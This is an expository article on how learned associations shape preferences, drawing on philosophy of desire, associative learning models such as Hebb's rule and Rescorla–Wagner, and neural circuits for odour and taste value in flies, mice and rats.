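# How learned associations shape preferences, and whether learned and intrinsic preferences can be separated

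## What innate, learned and intrinsic mean, and how associations form

A preference is a disposition to favour one thing over another. It can show in what a person or animal chooses, how hard they work to get something, how their body reacts or, in people, how they rate things. Some preferences develop without any relevant experience. Many others form because something occurred, usually more than once, together with something that already mattered, such as food, warmth or pain.

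Millions of people enjoy coffee even though it is bitter and people often reject bitter tastes. Babies, by contrast, show a strong liking for sweetness at birth. *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies* (2026) attributes this difference to evolution, because sweetness signals energy and many toxic plants taste bitter. According to *Beyond Sensory Properties* (2026), people come to like coffee because the effects of caffeine reinforce the taste that precedes them. That review cites a large genetic study in which Ong and colleagues found that people with a high inherited sensitivity to the bitterness of quinine drank less coffee, while people with a high sensitivity to the bitterness of caffeine drank more. Regular drinkers also seem to still notice the bitterness. Gotow and colleagues, whose work appears in *How we learn to like* (2025), found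 that frequent drinkers of canned coffee rated it as more bitter than occasional drinkers did. Both findings compare different people rather than following the same people as the taste develops, so they are consistent with the caffeine explanation but don't establish it.

Even if the explanation is right, it is unclear what the drinker now prefers. She may want coffee only for the alertness that follows, or she may now like coffee itself. Asking whether her taste is "intrinsic or learned" does not help, because the phrase confuses where the preference came from with what it does for her.

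### Origin and role

An innate preference develops without experience of the thing's consequences, while a learned preference exists because of experience. Researchers have never agreed on what "innate" means. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews proposals to define it as what the genes specify, as what develops in the same way across environments, or as what the environment triggers without teaching, along with a proposal to drop the word from science. The narrower definition in terms of consequences avoids much of this dispute, but people can still mistake a fixed preference for an innate one. In the 1920s the social psychologist Luther Lee Bernard complained that his colleagues called any fixed pattern of action an instinct, whether it was inherited or acquired. A learned taste can likewise be automatic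 and hard to change. A preference can also appear some time after birth without being learned. For example, infants begin to favour salt at four to five months, and the usual explanation is evolutionary.

The second distinction concerns the role a preference plays. An intrinsic preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something only as a means to something else. Someone can want a thing both for its own sake and as a means. *Desire* (2009), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. His desire still counts as intrinsic, because it is at least partly for the child's sake.

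One way to find out what someone wants for its own sake is to keep asking why. The encyclopedia entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with goodness. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "It just is." The same questioning works on wants. A commuter wants a ticket to board the train, and wants to board the train to see a friend. Animals can't answer such questions, though, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews evidence that people who try to explain their own choices sometimes construct false explanations.

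An intrinsic preference is a preference for something as an end, or for its own sake, but philosophers also use "intrinsic" in other ways. Someone can want a worthless thing for its own sake, so an intrinsic preference is no evidence of intrinsic value in the moral philosopher's sense. Some philosophers reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) separates this from final value, the value a thing has as an end, and reports that Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all hold that the two can diverge. For example, a ring may matter to someone for its own sake because her grandmother wore it, which is a fact about its history rather than its internal properties.

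Since origin and role are separate matters, there are four possible combinations.

| | Held as an end | Held only as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | A newborn's liking for sweetness | A hatchling lizard's untaught preference for shade, if it seeks shade only to cool down |
| **Learned** | A supporter's wish that a team should win | A commuter's wish for a train ticket |

Sweetness signals energy, which may explain why the liking for it evolved, but this doesn't mean that newborns seek sweetness in order to get energy. A trait's function is different from the aim of the creature that has it. The lizard example is hypothetical and open to dispute, because an animal that wants shade as a means must somehow connect shade with coolness. Animals usually form such connections through experience or reasoning, so innate preferences for things that are only means are probably rare.

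The supporter is the most important example because he shows that a preference can be both learned and intrinsic. *Desire* describes Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. Nothing innate in his mind could have been directed at that team, yet he seems to want the victory for its own sake. John Stuart Mill's miser likewise starts by valuing money for what it buys and ends by loving the money itself.

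The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes that association is enough to make someone want a thing for its own sake. A young child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. If the child notices the connection, it will want its mother as a means to them. Whether or not it notices, on Schroeder's account, the learning that follows each satisfied desire will also tend to make the child want her presence for its own sake. Michael Smith suggests that such a desire can arise through reasoning instead. On his view, someone who believes that she would want to give to the poor if she were rational will tend to acquire that desire. It is hard to tell, however, whether she then wants to give for its own sake or only as a way of satisfying an older desire to be rational or moral.

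Psychological hedonists reject both accounts. They hold that people want only pleasure for its own sake, and that this desire is innate. On their view, Ben wants the win for the enjoyment it will bring him. But if he would still care about the result when he was sure of feeling just as happy after a defeat, he must want something besides enjoyment.

### Conditioning, wanting and liking

Classical conditioning is one of the two main procedures psychologists use to study how associations form. An animal's response to a cue changes because the cue was paired with an outcome, regardless of what the animal did. The cue (the conditioned stimulus) is neutral at first, while the outcome (the unconditioned stimulus) already matters to the animal. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell that had sounded when food appeared. *Preference vs Aversion*, from the lecture series Philosophical Issues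 in Behavioural Science, describes a lesser-known discovery of the same effect. For his 1902 doctoral dissertation, Edwin Twitmyer sounded a bell half a second before striking college students just below the kneecap. After several trials, the bell alone made some of their knees jerk. As far as anyone knows, the students did not become fond of the bell. Conditioning can therefore change behaviour without creating a preference, and evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

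In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, a rat gets food when it presses a lever. The rat may learn a habit, in which seeing the cage triggers the pressing, or it may learn that pressing brings food, and its behavior looks the same in either case.

In extinction, after an animal has learned an association, the experimenter keeps presenting the cue without the outcome, or lets the animal press a lever that no longer delivers anything. The response usually fades. This procedure tests whether a preference lasts without the outcome. A faded response does not show that the animal has lost the association, because Pavlov observed extinguished responses returning after a rest.

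"Preferring" a thing covers at least two processes, wanting (the motivation to obtain it) and liking (the pleasure of having it). Until the late 1980s Berridge and his colleagues, like most neuroscientists, assumed that the two went together and that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure. They tested this by observing how rats react to tastes. Rats lick rhythmically when they taste something sweet, as human babies do, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. When the researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food but still reacted normally to sweetness on the tongue. Electrically stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat avidly, but they showed no more signs of pleasure than before.

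Rats cannot report whether they feel pleasure when they lick, and some scientists, including Joseph LeDoux, doubt that animal research can establish feelings of any kind. Human evidence strengthens the case that wanting and pleasure can change separately. Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's reports of wanting more of a food or drug without lowering their ratings of how pleasant it is. Among patients with Parkinson's disease who take newer drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, 15% or more develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, that do not seem to bring extra pleasure. An association may therefore make a person pursue something more without making it more pleasant, and researchers who measure only pursuit cannot tell whether the pleasure has changed too.

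### Why co-activity is not enough

The best-known account of how nerve cells store an association comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form the rule is

change in weight = rate × activity of first cell × activity of second cell

where the weight is the strength of the connection, or synapse, and the rate is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. With a rate of 0.1 and both activities at 1, the weight rises by 0.1. If either cell is silent, the product is zero and nothing changes. Modellers adapt the rule in many ways. In *Toward reproducible models of sequence learning*, for instance, the two firing rates must together exceed a threshold before they count. The dependence on two factors, one from each cell, is common to the whole family.

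Hebb's rule does not take into account whether an action had a good result. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate this with an animal in a T-shaped maze. When the animal decides to turn left at the junction, cells that represent its location fire together with cells that represent the decision. They fire in the same way whether the left arm contains cheese, is empty or delivers an electric shock. The rule therefore strengthens the connection between them by the same amount in each case, and repetition alone would entrench whatever the animal happened to do.

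Hebb's rule can partly get around this if the second cell already drives approach to food. Linking a bell to that cell then gives the bell some of the food's power to prompt approach. But the rule only transfers value that was already in the circuit.

The more general solution is a third signal. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe a process in two stages. Joint activity first sets a temporary flag at the synapse, known as an eligibility trace, which marks the connection as a candidate for change. The weight then moves only if a further signal arrives while the flag lasts:

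change in weight = flag × third signal

The earlier example would set a flag of 0.1. If the third signal is +1, for an outcome better than expected, the weight rises by 0.1. A signal of −1 lowers it by the same amount, and a signal of zero leaves it unchanged. Dopamine is one candidate for carrying this signal. The signal reaches very many synapses at once but changes only those with a flag, so it can strengthen the particular connection that led to a success.

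The flag also bridges the delay between a decision and its reward. Nerve cells fire within milliseconds, but the cheese may arrive seconds after the turn. The flag fades gradually: if its time constant were two seconds, about 37% of it would be left two seconds after the decision. This was only a theoretical proposal for decades, but in 2018 Gerstner and colleagues reviewed physiological experiments in three brain regions that supported flags lasting for seconds.

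The third signal can mark an event as good or bad, but it can also mark it as surprising or novel. An animal may need to remember a novel thing whether or not it was good. A signal of worth requires a standard for what is good or bad. Food must already count as good, and injury as bad, before either can teach an animal to value anything else. In a computer model of an agent, the programmer writes this standard as a reward function. The program uses it to learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state.

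### How fast an association grows

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's model, from 1972, describes the growth of an association from one trial to the next. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls it the cornerstone of modern associative learning theory, while noting that it has crucial shortcomings. Let V be the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and let λ be the greatest strength that the outcome can support. In the form that *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* applies to single bees, each trial changes V by

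change in V = α(λ − V)

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the cue had led the animal to expect.

With α = 0.3, λ = 1 and a cue that starts at V = 0, the first pairing adds 0.3 × (1 − 0), so V becomes 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.21, and V becomes 0.51. The third adds 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.147, and V becomes 0.657. Each pairing closes 30% of the remaining gap between V and λ, so V is 1 − 0.7ⁿ after n pairings and about 0.97 after ten. The gains shrink because less remains to be learned, which matches the flattening curves that experimenters observe, as *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) explains.

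The same equation describes extinction. When the outcome stops coming, λ drops to 0, the error becomes negative, and each trial removes 30% of the remaining strength. From 0.657, the strength falls to 0.46, then 0.32, then 0.23. *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning* gives the continuous version, in which V decays exponentially. One shortcoming of the model is that it can't explain why the response can return after a rest, since the association has decayed to nothing.

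When several cues are present, they share a single error. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* gives the full rule, which subtracts the summed strengths of all the cues on that trial from λ. Suppose a tone already predicts a shock perfectly, with V = 1, and the experimenter adds a light. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength, however often it accompanies the shock. Psychologists call this blocking. Under Hebb's rule alone, the light would have gained strength on every trial just by being present. The two rules can be combined by using the prediction error as the third signal. Co-activity then determines which connections may change, and the error determines by how much and in which direction.

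### Stored and computed value

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, V is a stored value that an animal learns from experience and revises with later experience of the cue. An animal could instead calculate a cue's value when needed, by recalling what the cue leads to and considering how good that outcome is now. In the simplest case, this value is the probability of the outcome multiplied by its current worth. Both methods produce the same behaviour after ordinary training, so that behaviour cannot show which one the animal uses.

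The revaluation test can show whether a rat stores a value for a cue or computes it from the current worth of the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and now approaches when it hears the tone. The experimenter changes the worth of the food without sounding the tone, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal. The tone is then sounded again without food, because a rat that tasted the unwanted food after the tone could learn a new association. If the rat stored a value of 0.657 for the tone, that value is unchanged, since nothing has happened in the tone's presence to revise it, and the rat should still approach. If the rat computes the value and the food is now worth 0, the tone is also worth 0, and the rat should stay where it is, even on the first trial. Revaluation differs from extinction in that it changes how much the outcome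 matters rather than what follows the cue.

The same logic applies to actions. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson distinguishes goal-directed processes, which depend on the link between an action and its outcome and on the outcome's current value, from habits, in which a situation triggers an action that was rewarded in the past. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would no longer eat appears to be acting out of habit.

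An animal may need to encounter an outcome again before its plans reflect a change in the outcome's value. The Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science lecture notes illustrate this with Dickinson's own experience. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and became mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the fruit, and when he managed a bite, he could not bear it. His walk was directed at a goal, but he still valued the melon as he had before his illness. This is one man's recollection, but the notes also cite experiments by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, published in 1991, in which sugar solution still ranked high among rats' preferences after they had become averse to it. A failed revaluation test can therefore mean either that the value was stored or that the animal computed it from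 an outdated estimate. Experimenters can check which by letting the animal taste the outcome after the change in value, before the test.

The test also doesn't settle whether someone wants a thing as a means or for itself. If the coffee drinker's doctor told her that caffeine was now harming her, and she lost all interest in coffee, even decaffeinated coffee, it would be reasonable to conclude that she had wanted it as a means. If she remained interested, she might have come to want coffee for itself, or she might be drinking it out of habit. Deciding between these would require knowing more, such as whether she still enjoys the taste and whether she would go to any trouble to get it.

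Three questions apply to any preference, whether in a fly, a rat, a person or a computer program. Is it innate or acquired? Does it change when the thing that gave rise to it changes in value? Does it act as an end or as a means?

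## Odours in fruit flies: how synapses store a learned preference

Fruit flies approach some odours and avoid others without training, but experience with shock or sugar can change these preferences. Researchers have mapped the fly brain's wiring and can switch chosen cells on or off, so they can look for the connections that hold a learned preference. In the standard experiment, a group of flies smells one odour for a minute while receiving electric shocks, then smells a second odour without shocks. Later the flies choose between the two odours in a T-shaped maze. The experimenters train another group with the odours swapped and average the two results, which cancels out any innate preference for one odour over the other. The remaining preference is due to learning.

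### Two routes through the brain

An odour signal travels from the antennae to a relay station, the antennal lobe. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) describes how cells there pass it on to the lateral horn and the mushroom body. Researchers associate the lateral horn with innate responses, such as attraction to the smell of yeast, and the mushroom body with learned ones. According to *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain* (2021), odour signals in mammals likewise go to both a part of the amygdala implicated in innate behaviour and the piriform cortex, which is implicated in learned behaviour.

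The wiring fits this division. Inputs to the lateral horn follow much the same pattern in every fly, so evolution could have shaped the response to a particular odour. But inputs to the mushroom body's principal cells, the Kenyon cells, differ from one fly to the next. A Kenyon cell that responds to vinegar in one fly may respond to something else in another, so flies can hardly inherit a response to that cell's activity.

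Direct evidence about behaviour came more slowly. As late as 2019, *Functional and anatomical specificity in a higher olfactory centre* noted that functional evidence for the lateral horn's role "has been hard to come by". Some researchers had disabled the mushroom body and attributed the remaining behaviour to the lateral horn. But some cells in the antennal lobe send signals to neither centre, so other parts of the brain could have produced that behaviour.

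### How a fly learns to avoid an odour

Each side of the brain has about 2,000 Kenyon cells. An odour reliably activates only about 5% of them, or roughly 100 cells, according to *Cyclic nucleotide-induced bidirectional long-term synaptic plasticity in Drosophila mushroom body* (Yamada, Davidson and Hige, 2024). Because so few respond, two odours mostly activate different cells, so the fly can attach a different value to each odour. The long fibres of the Kenyon cells run through 15 compartments. Each compartment has its own output neurons, which carry signals to the rest of the brain, and its own dopamine neurons, which respond to rewards such as sugar or punishments such as shock.

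Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014), in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, studied what the output neurons do. There are only 34 on each side of the brain, of 21 types. The researchers bred flies in which red light would activate particular output neurons, then put about 20 flies at a time in a dark circular arena 10 cm across. They lit two of its four quadrants red for 30 seconds, and later lit the other two. Even with no odour and no training, flies avoided the light when it activated some types of output neuron and gathered in it when it activated others. All the types that repelled flies used the chemical messenger glutamate, and all those that attracted them used GABA or acetylcholine.

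When the researchers activated two groups of neurons that both attracted flies, or both repelled them, the effect was generally stronger than with either group alone. Activating opposing groups together produced an intermediate response. The flies' preference therefore seems to depend on a balance across many output neurons. Flies that avoided the light turned back at its edge at different moments and in different directions, so their avoidance was not a fixed movement. Across the groups of flies, preference for the light also had almost no correlation with changes in walking speed. The neurons seem to make a place more or less attractive, while other circuits seem to control the details of walking.

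Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, showed how training shifts this balance. They presented an odour and, moments later, used a laser to activate dopamine neurons that normally signal punishment. The flies learned to avoid the odour. Electrical recordings from an output neuron that promotes approach showed that, after training, the odour evoked less input from the Kenyon cells. The drop averaged around 80%, according to the team's leader, Glenn Turner, in Medical Xpress' *First direct evidence for synaptic plasticity in fruit fly brain* (2015). The neuron's response to control odours did not show this drop. The change occurred only when the odour came before the dopamine.

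A simplified example shows why a weaker connection can produce a new aversion. Suppose an odour drives one approach neuron and one avoidance neuron, each through a connection of strength 1. The two cancel out (1 − 1 = 0), and the fly is indifferent. If a shock then reduces the connection to the approach neuron by 80%, the balance becomes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the fly avoids the odour even though the connection to the avoidance neuron hasn't changed. Sugar can instead weaken the connection to the avoidance neuron. An 80% reduction there gives 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, and the fly approaches the odour.

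Aso and colleagues also tested which output neurons flies need for memory. They bred 23 lines of flies in which warming would silence different sets of output neurons, and tested the flies two hours after training. For odours paired with shock, only one line showed a clear impairment in the final tests. The neuron silenced in that line attracts flies when active, and the dopamine neuron that serves the same compartment was also necessary. Activating that dopamine neuron could replace the shock. Flies also needed this pair of cells to learn to avoid a colour, so the compartment seems to handle learned aversion in general. Eight lines showed impaired memory for odours paired with sugar, so learned attraction seems to involve more of the output neurons. But the researchers set strict criteria to avoid false positives, and acknowledge that they probably missed some of the cells involved.

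A single experience can also leave a fly with opposite preferences at different times. When Aso and colleagues paired an odour with a mildly intoxicating dose of alcohol vapour, flies avoided the odour half an hour later but preferred it the next day. When the researchers silenced one type of output neuron, the flies never switched to preferring the odour.

### Why this is not Hebb's rule

In its simplest form, the fly's learning rule is

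change in weight = −rate × Kenyon cell activity × dopamine

With a rate of 0.8 and both other factors at 1, the weight falls by 0.8, as in the example above. Hebb's rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together. This equation differs in having a minus sign and, more importantly, in leaving out the output neuron's activity.

Experiments by Yamada, Davidson and Hige suggest that the output neuron does not need to fire for learning to occur. They removed fly brains, activated Kenyon cells with light and applied puffs of dopamine while recording from an output neuron. They held this neuron at a constant voltage and filled it with a drug that blocks nerve impulses, yet its connections from the Kenyon cells still weakened. The three-factor rules that Gerstner and colleagues reviewed require activity on both sides of a connection, whereas the fly seems to need only Kenyon cell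 activity and dopamine.

The real rule is more complicated than the equation. Yamada, Davidson and Hige found that activating a different chemical pathway together with the Kenyon cells slowly strengthens the same connections. Some dopamine neurons release nitric oxide, which can trigger this pathway, so one neuron may be able to either strengthen or weaken a connection. Individual synapses also vary. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* (2023) measured calcium signals, which help to trigger the release of chemical messengers, and found that training raised them at some contacts and lowered them at others, even along the same fibre. The output neuron's overall response can still weaken.

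### Where innate and learned values meet

In *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) blocked a small group of the mushroom body's output neurons in untrained flies. The flies then approached an odour that they would normally have avoided. The mushroom body therefore contributes to preferences that no laboratory training has produced, so the two routes are not fully separate.

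Signals also pass from the mushroom body to the lateral horn. Aso and colleagues trained flies with repeated shocks and silenced a group of output neurons only during the test a day later. The flies showed almost no memory of the training. Four of the five cell types in the group send fibres to the lateral horn. Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues (2018), in *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers*, concluded that flies need this connection to retrieve a memory. So although the mushroom body stores the learned value, the fly acts on it partly through the lateral horn, which is associated with innate behaviour.

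The simplest account of how innate and learned values combine is that they add. *Common microbehavioral "footprint" of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion* (2017) proposes this as a working hypothesis for fly larvae. If a larva's innate attraction to an odour is +0.6 and a bad experience adds −0.4, the total is +0.2. The larva still approaches the odour, so an observer might conclude that it had learned nothing.

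Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences*, searched two maps of the fly brain's wiring for cells that combine innate and learned value. On each side of the brain, they identified about 1,400 neurons between the lateral horn, the mushroom body and a region involved in choosing actions. These neurons make most of their connections locally. One of them, SMP353, receives excitatory input from lateral horn cells that respond to fruit and yeast, and inhibitory input from lateral horn cells that respond to toxic bacteria. Mushroom body output neurons connect both to SMP353 and to some of the lateral horn cells that feed it. Learned value could therefore change the innate signals before they reach SMP353 and add to them once they arrive. The wiring makes this calculation possible, but recordings from living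 flies are needed to show whether SMP353 performs it.

An odour's innate value also affects what a fly learns. In *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* (2024), researchers recorded from more than 500 flies during training and found that dopamine neurons respond to odours as well as to shock and sugar. Early training weakens a source of inhibition on some of these neurons, which then signal the odour's combined innate and learned value. This signal controls whether a long-term memory forms. Two flies given identical shocks may therefore learn different amounts if one fly's odour was more unpleasant to begin with.

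Flies can also learn to avoid an odour without a separate reward or punishment. *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila* (2021) reports experiments in which flies were repeatedly exposed to an odour alone. The odour increasingly activated certain dopamine neurons, the matching output neurons responded less to it, and the flies came to avoid it. This aversion is learned, but it depends on the odour's ability to activate dopamine neurons, which the flies did not learn from shock or sugar. Innate and learned contributions to a fly's preference are still distinct, but a preference often combines both.

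### When a trained odour does the teaching

In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that one cue predicts an outcome, then learns about a new cue because it accompanies the first. A fly might smell odour A with sugar, and later smell odour B with odour A but no sugar. If it then prefers odour B, something other than sugar must have supplied the teaching signal. *Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body* (Jürgensen, Schmitt and Nawrot, 2024) used computer models to show that odour A could activate the dopamine neurons directly through the Kenyon cells, or indirectly through feedback from the output neurons.

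Training can give an odour more influence over these dopamine neurons. In *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body* (2021), researchers paired an odour with shock and then recorded from six types of dopamine neuron. After training, one type responded more strongly to the odour. This type serves the compartment that learned aversion depends on, as Aso and colleagues found.

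*Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (Yamada, Bushey and colleagues, 2023) traces a route for rewards through a cell called SMP108. This cell responds more to an odour once the fly has smelled it with a reward, and its responses change when the experimenters reward a different odour instead. A memory in one compartment can act through SMP108 to activate dopamine neurons in other compartments and start new learning there. SMP108 also receives input from the lateral horn, so the innate route may influence the teaching signal.

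Once odour A can teach the fly to prefer odour B, it reinforces learning as sugar does. This effect may not last, because each time the fly smells the two odours together without sugar, its learned preference for odour A also weakens, a process called extinction. Odour A's ability to reinforce learning also doesn't show whether the fly wants it for its own sake.

### Does the fly want the odour or the sugar?

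The weakened connections store a value for the odour but do not seem to store a full description of the outcome that produced it. Electric shock, heat and bitter taste appear to act largely through the same dopamine neuron, so the fly could not use the memory in that neuron's compartment to predict which of them to expect. If bitter food later became harmless, nothing in that compartment would change until the fly smelled the odour again. On this account, the fly's aversion should fail a revaluation test. Rewards leave a more specific record, because sweetness, nutritional value and water activate different dopamine neurons, which connect to different parts of the mushroom body.

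Such a test is difficult to run on a fly. In *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules* (2016), researchers trained flies to avoid an odour by activating a dopamine neuron while presenting it. When they activated the same neuron again a few minutes later without the odour, the avoidance almost disappeared. Presenting the odour alone reduced it only modestly. An experimenter who altered the outcome between training and test could therefore erase the memory and mistake the change in preference for a sign that the fly had recalculated the odour's value.

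Larvae provide some evidence about what learned preferences are for. *Common microbehavioral "footprint"* reports that they become attracted to an odour that has been paired with sugar, but stop showing this learned attraction when sugar is already present. They show a learned aversion only when the punishment is present. Neither sugar nor punishment affects their innate attraction to odours. The larvae thus follow a learned odour when it could lead to something they lack, and avoid one when there is something to escape. One would expect this if approaching or avoiding the odour were a means to an end. But the larvae needn't have sugar in mind, because a circuit in which the taste of sugar switches off learned attraction would produce the same behaviour.

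Even an adult fly's learned preference may consist of more than one tendency. According to *Nicotinic receptor in dopamine neurons mediates learned odor choice* (2026), choosing between two odours and being drawn towards the source of one depend on different combinations of output neurons, and the two can occur separately. A fly could therefore appear to have a learned preference in one test but not in another.

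### Changing the value of a memory in mice

In the fly, Kenyon cells identify an odour and their connections to the output neurons store its learned value. An experiment on mice suggests a similar separation between the memory of a place and its value. In 2014, Roger Redondo, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled cells that were active while male mice received foot shocks or spent time with females. In some mice they labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus important for memory of places and events. In others they labelled cells in the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in emotional responses. The label made the cells sensitive to blue light, so the researchers could later use light to reactivate them.

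At first, reactivating labelled cells had the same effect in the dentate gyrus and the amygdala. Mice avoided the part of the test box where light reactivated cells labelled during shocks, and favoured it if the cells had been labelled while females were present. The researchers then reactivated each mouse's labelled cells during the opposite experience, so mice with a shock memory met females and mice with a memory of females received shocks. When they repeated the test, the effect of the dentate gyrus cells had reversed, so that reactivating cells from the shock memory attracted the mice and reactivating cells from the pleasant memory repelled them. The effect of the amygdala cells did not reverse.

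The memory's value was therefore not a permanent property of the cells in the dentate gyrus. The effect of activating those cells on the amygdala also changed, which suggests that the value depended on the connections between the two regions. However, the experiment was not a revaluation test, because the researchers changed the value by pairing the memory with something new.

Later recordings from another part of the hippocampus suggest the same thing. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) describes work by Biane and colleagues in which sugar and the scent of female urine, both attractive to mice, activated different groups of cells. Each group stayed stable even after training reversed the value of what it represented. But Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022) reported in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* that positive and negative memories occupy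 separate groups of hippocampal cells. The two findings may be compatible, since pleasant and painful experiences usually differ in what happened as well as in how good they were.

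## Flavours paired with illness or nourishment

Newborn babies like sweetness, and they wrinkle their noses and grimace at bitter solutions, as *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* describes. Rats and mice have similar innate reactions. Yet one bout of sickness can put someone off a sweet food for months. Because flavours have a strong innate value and also take on new values quickly, they show how learning affects an existing preference.

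### How the brain gives a taste its value

Separate groups of cells in the mouse's taste cortex respond to sweetness and to bitterness. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues showed in 2018 that these groups send fibres to different areas of the amygdala. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* explains that sweet signals go to the basolateral amygdala and bitter ones to the central amygdala. Mice licked more at plain water when the researchers activated the sweet route with light, and less when they activated the bitter route. According to the Zuker Lab, where the team worked, manipulating these routes could also reverse the value of a real sweet or bitter taste. Mice with a silenced amygdala no longer acted as though sweetness was good and bitterness bad, but they could still tell the two apart.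 The mouse brain therefore seems to register what a taste is separately from how good it is, much as the fly brain does with odours.

*Neuroscience of taste* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues engineered mice so that the nerve fibres for sweetness connected to bitter-sensing cells, and vice versa. These mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. This suggests that mice inherit an attraction to whatever activates the sweet pathway, rather than to sugar itself.

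The routes may be less separate than these experiments suggest. *Recognizing Taste* (2019) notes that some taste neurons respond to only one taste quality and others to several. *Mapping Fos-immunoreactive neurons activated by intra-oral infusion of quinine, sucrose or water* found that the taste cortex and four parts of the amygdala responded about equally to bitter quinine and to sugar. But that method counts the active cells in each area, so it could miss separate groups of cells lying side by side.

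Illness can quickly override an unlearned preference. In *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), hungry mice offered ordinary chow and an unfamiliar high-fat food ate more of the high-fat food. Other mice ate the high-fat food for half an hour and were then injected with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. The next day they ate much less of it than mice given a harmless injection, although lithium did not reduce how much chow mice ate. The researchers call the original preference innate, but the mice could have begun to learn about the effects of fat during the meal.

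Zhan and colleagues also made mice avoid sugar by activating certain midbrain cells while they drank it. One pathway that excites these cells was more active when mice drank quinine than when they drank water. A learned aversion may therefore use some of the same circuitry as an innate one.

### Why rats connect tastes with illness

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which cues rats associate with illness and which with shock. They gave rats a spout that delivered saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise at each lick. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or lithium, and gave others shocks to the feet. When they tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while those that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals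 rejected the paper. His team repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets, and found that illness made rats avoid the taste while shock made them avoid the size.

A simple difference in strength between the cues cannot explain this pattern. In the full Rescorla–Wagner model, the learning rate is the product of one number for the cue and another for the outcome. Suppose the numbers are 0.6 for the taste, 0.2 for the light, 1 for illness and 0.5 for shock. The taste and light then have rates of 0.6 and 0.2 with illness, and 0.3 and 0.1 with shock. With any positive numbers, the cue that gains strength faster with illness also gains it faster with shock. Garcia and Koelling's rats did not follow this rule, so the rate must depend on the combination of cue and outcome.

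Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Illness might have made rats wary of tastes, and shock might have made them wary of lights and noises, without any learned connection. In 1981 he and Van Miller found that such effects occur but fade. Rats drank less of a novel saccharin solution 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours after. They avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later.

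Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either lithium, which causes illness, or a shock. The next day the researchers gave each rat the other treatment, so every conditioned rat had experienced both illness and shock before the test. Several days later, rats almost completely stopped drinking if saccharin had preceded illness or the light had preceded shock. They showed no sign of learning if saccharin had preceded shock or the light had preceded illness.

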